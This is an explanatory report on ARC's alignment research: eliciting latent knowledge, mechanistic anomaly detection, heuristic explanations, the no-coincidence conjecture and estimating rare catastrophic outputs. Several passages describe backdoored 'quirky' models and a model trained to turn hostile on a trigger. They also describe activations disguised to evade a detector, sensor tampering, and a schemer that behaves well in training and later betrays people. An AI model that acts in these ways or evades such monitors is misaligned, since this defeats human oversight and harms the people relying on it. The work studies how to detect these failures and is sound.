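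Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models that give wrong answers on cue. The models answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the question, but when "Bob" appears they make a systematic mistake, such as accepting a sum whose first digit is one too high. The team fitted probes only on Alice's questions and then tested them on Bob's.

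They scored the results by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers, and 75 per cent when it was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. In that harder test CCS recovered 54 per cent, but only 15 per cent when it used all the questions without labels, as its designers had intended.

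Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of MAD. They ran probes at every layer of the model on Alice's easy questions, fitted a bell curve to the outputs, and flagged questions whose outputs fell far from its centre. With the best probes, this method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's at an average AUROC of 0.95.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger and colleagues, describes a setting closer to the vault. They generated stories with questions about what happened, and gave each story both the true answer and a "measurement" that could be wrong. A detector learns from stories whose measurements are known to be right, then has to find false measurements in other stories. Unlike the quirky models, these models are not trained on the true answers, so the test is less like overseeing a capable model that already knows them.

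### Does anomaly detection work?

The quirky models were a flawed test of MAD because every normal question mentioned Alice and every abnormal one mentioned Bob, so a detector might just react to an unfamiliar name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones, and tested the detectors on names they had never seen. On Mistral 7B, detection became easier on only one task, and often became much harder.

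They trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried many kinds of detector on each. Some used activations, and others measured how much the answer would change if part of the network were altered. The table shows the average AUROC across their detectors for four of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
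| Judging a city's population | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Most detectors did well on arithmetic, but none worked on every model and task. On reviews, even the best detector scored only 0.76 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. Some other failures have mundane causes. In one set of science questions, for example, the right answer was "true" for over 99 per cent of the trusted questions and "false" for over 99 per cent of the test questions. But Llama had learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the population and review questions, so there was a difference to detect.

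Using more detectors of the same kind probably wouldn't help much, because detectors that looked at activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Johnston and colleagues concluded that MAD might be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and tests.

A newer method looks much stronger, at least on backdoors. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how the loss on each input responds. If the model uses the same mechanism on two inputs, their losses should rise and fall together. If an input's loss doesn't move with that of any trusted example, the model is probably using a different mechanism on it.

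For image classifiers, they used a score that is 0.5 for a defence with no effect and 1 for one that stops every attack without reducing accuracy. Their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. Its lead was much smaller, 0.63 to 0.59, when the attacker had altered only 0.1 per cent of the training data.

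They also trained a small language model to turn hostile when a user's biography suggests that the user is a software engineer. Their method detected this with an AUROC of 0.98, while the best of four activation-based detectors got 0.76. When they trained a model to make its activations look normal during an attack, the scores were 1.00 and 0.91, respectively.

The method needs more computation than detectors based on activations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check cases already flagged by a detector that needs less. The method also needs a set of examples for which developers trust both the model's answers and how it reached them. A backdoor that researchers insert is probably an unusually distinct mechanism, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a model that has learned to deceive on its own.

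Other work in 2026 returned to extracting latent knowledge from models. *MechELK* (2026) locates features that seem to carry knowledge, checks whether they affect the output, then extracts the knowledge without changing the weights. It identified latent knowledge in 78.3 per cent of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report the model's latent knowledge, instead of using an outside probe.

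### Harmless novelty and lifelong schemers

These experiments leave open what a detector should do when something harmless happens for the first time. Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond drops back into place. If the training cases included no nanobots, it is hard to say whether the diamond stayed in the vault "for the usual reason". Matolcsi doubts that anyone can draw a line between this rescue and tampering.

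His colleagues at ARC agreed that such outlandish cases would cause false alarms, but he expected false alarms to be much more common, perhaps occurring whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. He wasn't sure the disagreement meant much, because nobody had a working algorithm.

Christiano had himself pointed out in 2022 that if nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, a clever new defence could look just as suspicious as tampering. He thought this might be acceptable when looking for deceptive alignment, since people could examine each unfamiliar case. For the vault, he hoped to define the diamond's safety more precisely by using two sensors.

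Xu explained this as wanting the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but to be in the vault for any reason. Suppose that a camera and a scale each report a diamond half the time. They both report one 50 per cent of the time, rather than the 25 per cent expected if they were unrelated, because a real diamond sets off both. A new defence still makes both sensors report a diamond by keeping it in the vault. A robber who tampers with both sensors has to fool each one separately, and this happened so rarely in training that an explanation can leave it out and still cover 99.9 per cent of the model's behaviour. That explanation won't account for the sensors agreeing during the robbery, so the detector can flag the robbery and let the new defence pass.

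ARC mostly put the details aside until it had a better account of explanations. It later turned to a related idea, which Matolcsi calls the fragility of sensor tampering. Removing half the steps from a plan to tamper with the cameras may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. An honest plan to protect the diamond may also fail if it loses half its steps, but the cameras will still agree. A detector could try removing different steps and look for such contradictions.

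Matolcsi finds this clever but doubts that it is enough. Trying every combination of steps would take exponential time, though he thinks a good search might avoid that. An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and removing half of its own steps might then just make the whole scheme fail. The method could also flag an honest AI. If a robber attacks all the cameras and the AI defends them, removing half of the AI's steps leaves some cameras undefended, and the pictures contradict each other. ARC had no solution to this last problem.

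ARC hoped the contradictions would show up if the detector removed parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. Matolcsi never understood how that would work. The explanation for an honest success includes facts such as gravity being constant, and he has no idea whether the predicted pictures would still make sense without those facts.

His objection about deceptive alignment is harder to answer. A scheming model may choose every action for the same reason, that it best helps the model gain power later. That reason would explain both its good behaviour in training and its later betrayal of people. If "the usual reason" is broad enough to cover new situations, it may cover the betrayal too.

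Xu's answer is the date check. A schemer's good behaviour depends on something that was always true in training, such as there being no chance of getting away with murder, and the detector should notice when that changes. But many harmless facts are also always true in training, and Xu accepts that a detector could raise an alarm just because a model sees the year 2024 for the first time. Matolcsi adds that a schemer might already have been taking small, invisible subversive actions during training. In that case, the condition for good behaviour would not always have held in training, and a later betrayal would not be entirely new.

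The 2026 method faces the same difficulty. According to Keenan and colleagues, it works because a hidden mechanism has to rely on weight changes that hardly affect normal behaviour. If a schemer's good behaviour and its betrayal both come from the same planning, such changes may not exist.

In June 2026, Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center listed MAD as an optional part of ARC's plan. He thought it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked. But nobody had turned it into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone found serious evidence for it. He could not explain how it would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could. Many of his colleagues were still optimistic, but ARC had mostly set the work aside while it tried to understand why models achieve a low loss at all.

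## Heuristic arguments and what counts as an explanation, 2022 to 2025

Mechanistic anomaly detection needs a formal explanation of a model's usual behaviour. A proof would count as one, but ARC expected proofs about large networks to be infeasible. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed a looser standard based on how mathematicians estimate things they can't prove.

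### Estimating without proof

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. When the three authors wrote, nobody had proved that there are infinitely many, but a short calculation suggests that there are. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about $1/\ln^2 N$, so there should be about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs below $N$, which grows without limit as $N$ increases.

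The step that isn't a proof is the presumption of independence. If nobody has pointed out a relation between two quantities, the best guess for the average of their product is the product of their averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

Anyone who notices a relation can revise the guess. If $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. But $x+2$ is also more likely than usual to be divisible by 3 or by 5. The first effect multiplies its chance of being prime by 0.75, and the second by about 0.94. The corrections for larger primes get smaller, and all the corrections together raise the estimate by about 30 per cent.

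Sometimes a revision overturns the conclusion. The same calculation predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, but one number in every such pair is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3.

Other relations are much harder to spot. If cubes were scattered at random, we would expect $a^3+b^3=c^3$ to have about three solutions in whole numbers up to a million, and infinitely many overall, but it has none. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution would have to arise this way, so without small solutions there are no solutions at all. For fourth powers, the same heuristic correctly predicts that $a^4+b^4+c^4=d^4$ has solutions, though very sparse ones. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that it has none, and Noam Elkies found one in 1988.

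Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and guessed that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for over 75 per cent of them. They warned against taking the figure too seriously because, without a formal standard, they were judging their own arguments.

### The heuristic estimator

ARC wanted a program that could assess heuristic arguments. A proof verifier takes a statement and a purported proof, and accepts the statement only if every step is valid. A heuristic estimator, written $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \pi)$, takes a mathematical expression $Y$ and an argument $\pi$, and outputs a best guess at the value of $Y$ given $\pi$, or given no argument if there is none. Like a verifier, it doesn't have to come up with the arguments, so its estimates are only as good as the arguments it receives.

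*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of a heuristic estimate. Let $Y$ be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. With no information about the 20 digits, the estimate of $Y$ is 90, because a random digit averages 4.5. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all 20 proofs, the estimate equals the true value, 78.

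The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up, so the estimate of $2X + 3Y$ is twice the estimate of $X$ plus three times the estimate of $Y$.
- If $\pi$ includes a proof that $Y$ is at least zero, the estimate is at least zero, whatever other arguments come with it.
- An irrelevant argument doesn't change the estimate.
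- Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change it either.
- If $\pi$ gives no reason to think that $X$ and $Y$ are related, then $\mathbb{G}(XY \mid \pi) = \mathbb{G}(X \mid \pi)\,\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \pi)$.

The properties that involve irrelevant or unrelated things are informal because nobody had defined "irrelevant" or "related". Even so, the three authors knew of no estimator with all six properties.

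They deliberately did not require a valid argument to always improve the estimate. Suppose that $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each either 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that $A = 1$ raises the estimate to 1. But if $B$ and $C$ are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse.

Someone who chooses which arguments to present can mislead the estimator with true statements. Letting an opponent reply doesn't always help. Suppose that a third of the terms in a long sum are 2 and the rest are −1, so that they average zero. If one debater reveals only 2s and the other only −1s, the estimate rises by 1 with each exchange. Christiano and colleagues thought that this problem affected only badly behaved quantities. They wrote that it would call the whole project into question if it affected quantities in general.

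Random sampling also fits the definition of a heuristic estimator, but it isn't what ARC wanted. If a circuit outputs 1 on 1,000 random inputs, it probably outputs 1 nearly always, but the test doesn't show why. The result would be the same if someone had rewritten the circuit beyond recognition without changing the function it computes. ARC wanted deductive estimators, which work forwards from a circuit's structure to its behaviour, because they might reveal the reason for an output as well as its frequency. ARC couldn't formally define the difference between deductive estimators and sampling. Banning randomness wouldn't be enough, since an estimator could test inputs chosen by a fixed rule and reveal just as little about the circuit.

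### Means, covariances and cumulants

A small logic circuit can illustrate how an estimator could work. The circuit's inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ are random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It is built from AND gates, which output 1 if both inputs are 1, and XOR gates, which output 1 if exactly one input is 1. The estimator's task is to estimate how often the circuit outputs 1.

$$(a \text{ AND } b) \text{ XOR } (b \text{ AND } c)$$

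Each AND gate outputs 1 a quarter of the time. If the two gates were independent, exactly one of them would output 1 with probability $2 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac34 = 0.375$.

An argument can now include the fact that both gates use $b$. If $b$ is 0, both gates output 0 and so does the circuit. If $b$ is 1, the circuit outputs 1 whenever $a$ and $c$ differ, which is half the time. The revised estimate is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.25$, which is exact because the circuit outputs 1 on two of the eight possible inputs.

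A program can make both estimates by working through the circuit gate by gate. In ordinary arithmetic, AND is multiplication, and the XOR of $x$ and $y$ is $x + y - 2xy$. Mean propagation keeps only the average of each gate's output and treats the inputs to every multiplication as independent. With $x = ab$ and $y = bc$, it gives

$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 - 2\left(\tfrac14 \times \tfrac14\right) = 0.375.$$

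Covariance propagation also keeps the covariance of each pair of values, which measures how far they rise and fall together:

$$\text{Cov}(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}[XY] - \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

For a product it uses the rule

$$\text{Cov}(X, YZ) \approx \text{Cov}(X,Y)\,\mathbb{E}[Z] + \text{Cov}(X,Z)\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

The covariance of $b$ with itself is $\tfrac14$, so the covariance of $ab$ with $b$ is $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac18$, and the covariance of $ab$ with $bc$ is $\tfrac18 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac1{16}$. The average of $xy$ is therefore $\tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{16} = \tfrac18$. The program's estimate for the whole circuit is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 - \tfrac28 = 0.25$, which includes the effect of the shared input without anyone having to identify it.

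Pairs aren't always enough. Let $X$ and $Y$ be independent coin flips worth 1 or −1, and let $Z = XY$. Any two of the three are independent and every covariance is zero, yet $XYZ$ is always 1. The third-order cumulant measures the part of a three-way relation that the means and covariances don't account for. It is the average product of the three variables' differences from their means, written $\mu$:

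$$\kappa(X,Y,Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[(X-\mu_X)(Y-\mu_Y)(Z-\mu_Z)\big].$$

For the coin flips it equals 1. Means are first-order cumulants, variances and covariances are second-order ones, and cumulants exist for groups of every size. Cumulant propagation tracks them up to some order and assumes the rest are zero. When values follow a joint bell curve, their cumulants above the second order are all zero, so covariance propagation in effect assumes that all the values follow a joint bell curve.

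A circuit with 1,000 gates has about half a million pairs of gates and over 160 million groups of three. To save time, an argument $\pi$ can list which cumulants to track, and the program sets the others to zero. An argument is useful when its list covers the few relations that matter.

Unfortunately, this shortcut can produce impossible answers. Suppose that $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, that $X$ and $Y$ have a covariance of 0.9, and that $Y$ and $Z$ do too. If $\pi$ doesn't list the covariance of $X$ and $Z$, the program sets it to zero and gets

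$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X - 2Y + Z)^2\big] = 1 + 4 + 1 - 3.6 - 3.6 + 0 = -1.2.$$

Cumulant propagation can give a negative estimate for the average of a square, which is provably impossible, so it lacks one of the six properties, respect for proofs. Two variables that both follow $Y$ so closely should also follow each other, and guessing a covariance of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ gives a sensible estimate of 0.42. A program can always make such a guess for covariances with a moderate amount of computation, but Christiano and colleagues knew no method for higher orders that avoided an exponential slowdown. Replacing every negative estimate with zero would have discarded information, and the estimates would no longer have been additive.

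ARC's researchers believed a better algorithm probably existed, and finding it was their research priority at the time. They said tracking more cumulants improved estimates in practice, but did not publish the experiments. An improved form of cumulant propagation later became the basis of ARC's 2026 results on random MLPs.

### Surprise accounting

By 2024 ARC had stronger reasons to prefer heuristic explanations to proofs. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others had trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to find the largest of several numbers, and proved lower bounds on its accuracy. One proof checked every possible input, which gave the best bound but took a very long time. Proofs that used the network's structure were shorter but gave looser bounds.

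The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that the proven bounds are loose because a proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between any two parts of the network, even if the interaction has nothing to do with the task. A heuristic explanation can presume that such interactions cancel out until someone shows that they don't. ARC wrote a heuristic explanation for the same transformer, and the resulting estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

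An accurate estimate isn't necessarily a good explanation, though. Checking every input gives a perfect answer and no insight. The 2022 paper had suggested subtracting an explanation's length from its score, and surprise accounting develops this idea. It measures everything in bits, where an event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains, given the explanation}.$$

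ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. The table shows how the count changes as someone notices more of the circuit's structure. Each row includes the observations from the rows above it.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
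| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each TRUE has one bit of surprise, the same as a coin landing heads. Noting that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND adds one bit to the explanation, but it lowers the surprise of each of the 256 results to 0.415 bits, because an OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time. Describing the pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits, one for each of 15 pairs of connections, and reduces the total surprise by barely more than that. But adding the seven pairs of AND and OR gates shows that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. Since a statement or its negation is always true, the circuit always outputs TRUE and no surprise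 remains.

ARC also suggested stopping the search for a better explanation once the total surprise matches the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour, since there is then no reason to expect one. In the example, ARC had filled in one half of the circuit at random and copied it in negated form, so no further structure was likely. For a real network, the plan was to start with a general explanation that has adjustable parameters and use gradient descent to reduce its total surprise while the network is training. If the network has memorised some facts and no explanation with lower total surprise exists, a list of those facts would be an adequate explanation.

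The weakness of this method is that total surprise depends on which alternatives are considered. Noticing the OR gate adds one bit if AND was the only alternative, but four bits if any of the sixteen possible two-input gates could have been there. ARC had no principled way to choose the set of alternatives, so total surprise did not yet have a definite value for a real network.

Another objection, from a critic in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, was that an explanation would have to cover any scheming, even though scheming doesn't improve performance or make the model simpler, yet leave out countless other details that don't affect performance. The critic saw no way to build in that preference. In the discussion of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC replied to a similar concern that developers could fine-tune an explanation to concentrate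 on the rare cases where a particular bad outcome might occur. ARC was already considering measures other than surprise accounting for that purpose.

### Errors that nobody can predict

"Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators" (2024) looked for a rule limiting how an estimator may combine explanations, rather than a way to score them. It starts from the principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. For example, someone who expects to raise her estimate after reading the next argument should raise it now.

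In symbols, let $\Pi$ be a set of arguments and $\Pi'$ a smaller set taken from it. The iterated estimation property is

$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \,\big|\, \Pi'\big) = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi').$$

In the square-root example, the estimate starts at 90. Before reading the proof about $\sqrt{101}$, the estimator should also give 90 as its guess of its later estimate. A stronger property, error orthogonality, requires the estimator to predict no correlation between its error and any estimate it could make from the arguments it has.

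Both properties proved hard to use. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising expressions of this form and copying the required answer, even if it estimated everything else badly. The properties also apply only to the estimator's estimates of its own outputs, so they don't determine what it should output for a simple sum.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a version that anyone could check from outside. Take a whole family of expressions with a known distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and a quantity $X$ that is easy to compute for each of them. The estimator is $X$-accurate if its errors have no correlation with $X$ on average over the family:

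$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[(Y - \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \pi))\,X\big] = 0.$$

If $X$ is always 1, $X$-accuracy means that the estimates are right on average. If $X$ is the estimate itself, it means that multiplying all the estimates by the same number wouldn't improve them. Suppose that $Y = 2c_1 + 3c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate $3c_2$ passes both tests. It isn't $c_1$-accurate, because its error is $2c_1$ and the average of $2c_1 \times c_1$ is 2, not 0, so anyone who knows $c_1$ can improve the estimate.

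Linear regression, which finds the best weighted sum of several estimates, always produces a merged estimate that is accurate with respect to each of them. But it requires the correlations between the estimates. The paper proves that calculating these correlations can be #P-hard, even for two simple estimates of the average product of many related bell-curve variables. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle.

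That theorem shows only that no efficient program can merge estimates exactly by weighted sums. The authors conjectured that no other efficient method would work either. They also proved that approximate merging is possible if the estimates don't overlap too much. But the running time can grow exponentially as two estimates become nearly identical, and it is an open question whether any method avoids this.

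A test on another problem was more discouraging, because there the merging itself was easy. The permanent of a square table of numbers is the sum of all the products one can form by taking one entry from each row and column. For a two-by-two table it is the sum of the two diagonal products, but for large tables it is extremely hard to compute. The presumption of independence gives three quick estimates, based on the row totals, the column totals and the grand total. In the two-by-two case these are

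$$E_{\text{row}} = \tfrac12 \times \text{(product of row totals)}, \quad E_{\text{col}} = \tfrac12 \times \text{(product of column totals)}, \quad E_{\text{all}} = \tfrac18 \times \text{(grand total)}^2.$$

Regression combines the three estimates as $E_{\text{row}} + E_{\text{col}} - E_{\text{all}} + \tfrac12$. For a 2×2 table with 3 in one corner and 0.1 everywhere else, the permanent is $3 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.31$. The row and column estimates both equal this exactly, but $E_{\text{all}}$ is about 1.36. The combined estimate is therefore −0.24, although a table of positive numbers can't have a negative permanent.

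Merging by multiplication and division would keep the result positive, and the researchers found a natural estimator that merges this way. But it fails the accuracy conditions, which involve addition and subtraction. The researchers concluded that defining good estimators by accuracy was unlikely to succeed, and they had no other formal version of their principle.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

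In 2025 ARC turned to the more basic question of whether the explanations it was looking for exist at all. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had proposed that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits of π instead of 10, mathematicians would expect to find out why. A trained network is similar, because its loss is far lower than that of a network with random weights. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns Gowers's idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

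The conjecture uses reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. Each circuit takes $3n$ bits and returns $3n$ bits. The coincidence, called $P$, is that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ such inputs, and in a random circuit each has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of producing such an output. The probability that none of them does is roughly

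$$\big(1 - 2^{-n}\big)^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

If $n$ is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. One would expect 1,024 of them to produce an output ending in ten zeros, and the chance that none does is about one in $10^{445}$. Some circuits do have the property, but for a reason. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is an efficient program $V$ that takes a circuit and an explanation $\pi$, and either accepts or rejects them, such that:

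- for every circuit with property $P$, there is a reasonably short $\pi$ that $V$ accepts;
- for 99 per cent of random circuits, there is no $\pi$ that $V$ accepts.

"Reasonably short" means that the length of $\pi$ grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. $V$ may make mistakes on the other 1 per cent. A circuit that leaves its first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern has about a 37 per cent probability of having property $P$ by chance. $V$ has to accept the circuits of this kind that have $P$, so it will probably accept some that don't. If the conjecture allowed no mistakes, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

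ARC had discarded two simpler versions. In the first, the coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. $V$ could then succeed by trying a few random inputs, with no explanation, and many random circuits give the same output on every input anyway. In the second, the coincidence was that a circuit with $2n$ input bits and $n$ output bits never outputs all zeros. This made sampling useless, but random circuits still didn't behave like random functions.

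Nobody has proved the conjecture, and ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it. A proof would have to show that no circuit has property $P$ by luck. ARC still thinks it is realistic to find a particular $V$ that probably works. The evidence so far is slight. Neyman, who works at ARC, reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the ones with property $P$ had a very obvious structure that explained it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an additional assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

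Even a proof of the conjecture might not give ARC what it wants, because $V$ could rely on a trick in which $\pi$ doesn't describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason like this than to be false for an unsatisfying reason.

Neural networks are not reversible circuits, and Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a step towards closing the gap. A coincidence is surprising only if a random network treats different inputs almost independently, so they worked out when this happens. They followed the correlation between a network's responses to two inputs from layer to layer. If the responses are uncorrelated in one layer, their correlation in the next is

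$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]},$$

where $\sigma$ is the network's non-linear function and $z$ follows a standard bell curve. For the common ReLU function this is $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. Later layers push the correlation towards 1, so a deep random ReLU network responds to almost all inputs in nearly the same way. For tanh, an S-shaped function that averages zero, the correlation stays at zero, and if it starts elsewhere it shrinks exponentially with depth. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that outputs become nearly independent exactly when the function is non-linear and has an average of zero. Lowering ReLU by about 0.4 is enough to meet this condition.

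Their proof relies on an approximation for wide networks that ignores some small terms. It also establishes a weaker kind of independence than reversible circuits have, and networks might need to be exponentially wide to match those circuits.

They then proposed a version of ARC's conjecture for tanh networks with $n$ inputs, each 1 or −1, and $n$ outputs, but took no position on whether it is true. In this version, the coincidence is that no input vector makes every output negative. There are $2^n$ possible input vectors, each with a chance of $2^{-n}$ of making every output negative, so a random network has one such vector on average. If the outputs are close to independent, about 37 per cent of random networks have none. As worded, the conjecture would then require $V$ to accept all of those networks while rejecting 99 per cent of random networks, which is impossible. The coincidence would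 be rare if the networks had fewer outputs than inputs.

### Whether one language is enough

ARC believes that there is a single "formal language" for the kinds of structure that produce such coincidences, much as there are formal languages for proofs. This is open to doubt, because mathematicians keep inventing new kinds of argument, and explaining some networks might require an idea that a language fixed in advance can't express. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and heuristic arguments might have similar gaps.

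Christiano and colleagues accepted part of this in 2022. They used a self-referential sentence, as Gödel had, to show that no estimator can become certain of every true statement. But they asked for a weaker property, which they called soundness: no true statement should end up with an estimated probability of zero that no further argument can raise. They knew of no self-referential sentence that rules this out.

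They also pointed to the history of mathematics. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. As far as they knew, it took many decades for anyone to find the heuristic reason. They thought most well-studied patterns also had heuristic reasons, including many patterns that nobody had proved. The best candidate for an exception was the consistency of strong axiom systems. Such a system allows infinitely many proofs, and it looks like a coincidence that none of them reaches a contradiction. They found plausible arguments on both sides and left the question open.

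This history is decent evidence that surprising patterns have explanations, but weaker evidence that there is a common language for them, because mathematicians found the explanations one at a time and judged each by intuition. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that some researchers don't share its view. It published the conjecture partly to give people something definite to disagree with, and said that a refutation might lead it to give up on explaining networks in this sense and change direction.

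The Alignment Research Center (ARC) changed direction later in 2025, though not because of a refutation. It adopted the more concrete aim of outperforming random sampling. ARC could then judge an explanation by the accuracy of the estimates it leads to, without first settling what an explanation is.

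## Estimating the probability of rare outputs, 2024 to 2025

In 2024, ARC first judged its methods by the accuracy of their estimates, a year before it made random sampling the standard to beat. Its earlier problems had been hard to score because nobody could say for certain whether a reporter had the right translation of "diamond", and total surprise had no definite value for a real network. A probability is a definite number, and anyone who can run the model enough times can check an estimate of it. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which Mark Xu wrote in September 2024, gives this as one reason to study how often a model does something very rare.

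ARC called the task low probability estimation (LPE). It starts with a model $M$, a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and a test $C$, which returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The aim is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big]$$

when this probability is too small for random sampling to detect with the available compute.

### Why a tiny probability matters

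Xu imagines an AI assistant that suggests actions for engineering projects and must never suggest one that creates a doomsday device. Even if only one test input in a trillion led to such a suggestion, those inputs could become common if conditions changed or users started looking for them.

The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and developers train the model until it handles them properly. This can correct only the failures the team finds. Xu suggests treating the team's search as a random process and estimating the probability that it would ever succeed. A team that has failed a million times may still have a one-in-a-billion chance of success on each attempt, and a good estimator could reveal this without finding an input that causes misbehavior.

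Hilton illustrates the idea in *Low probability estimation* with his example of a model that misbehaves once it believes the year is 2032. Testers write fake newspaper articles from that year, but the model detects that they name an implausible president. The testers then randomise the president's name and any other details they are unsure of. The resulting distribution may include a set of articles that would convince the model, even if nobody can say which. Suppose three neurons each check one detail, and the model misbehaves when all three fire. An estimator that finds this structure in the weights can multiply the three probabilities. If each neuron fires one time in 1,000, the estimate is one in a billion, and developers can adjust the weights to lower it.

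Such an estimate could be useful even if it were inaccurate. Plans for a doomsday device are so complex that an honest model would almost never produce them by accident, but a deceptive model would produce them deliberately if it mistook a test for a real situation. The estimator therefore only has to detect that some conditions would lead the model to produce such plans.

It is easy to estimate the probability that a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 gives a particular output, even though finding an input that gives that output is infeasible. The 256-bit outputs look random, so $2^{-256}$ is a good estimate.

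Xu sketches a method that generalises covariance propagation. It approximates the values in each layer in turn with a joint normal distribution or another simple distribution, then uses the final one to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

He also explains why it can fail. Suppose that the first layer calculates a random-looking yes-or-no function $h(x)$ and passes on both $x$ and the answer. The second layer calculates $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two answers match, which they always do. An estimator that keeps no record of how the first answer was calculated treats the two answers as independent coin flips and gives an output of 1 a probability of only 0.5. ARC concluded that an estimator would probably have to model all the layers together.

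### The test on small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared four methods on models small enough to find the right answers by brute force. Gabriel Wu was a visiting researcher at ARC. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. These models gave each of the 48,262 tokens in their vocabulary a score, called a logit, and output the token with the highest logit. The "catastrophe" was a model outputting one particular token, such as "tree".

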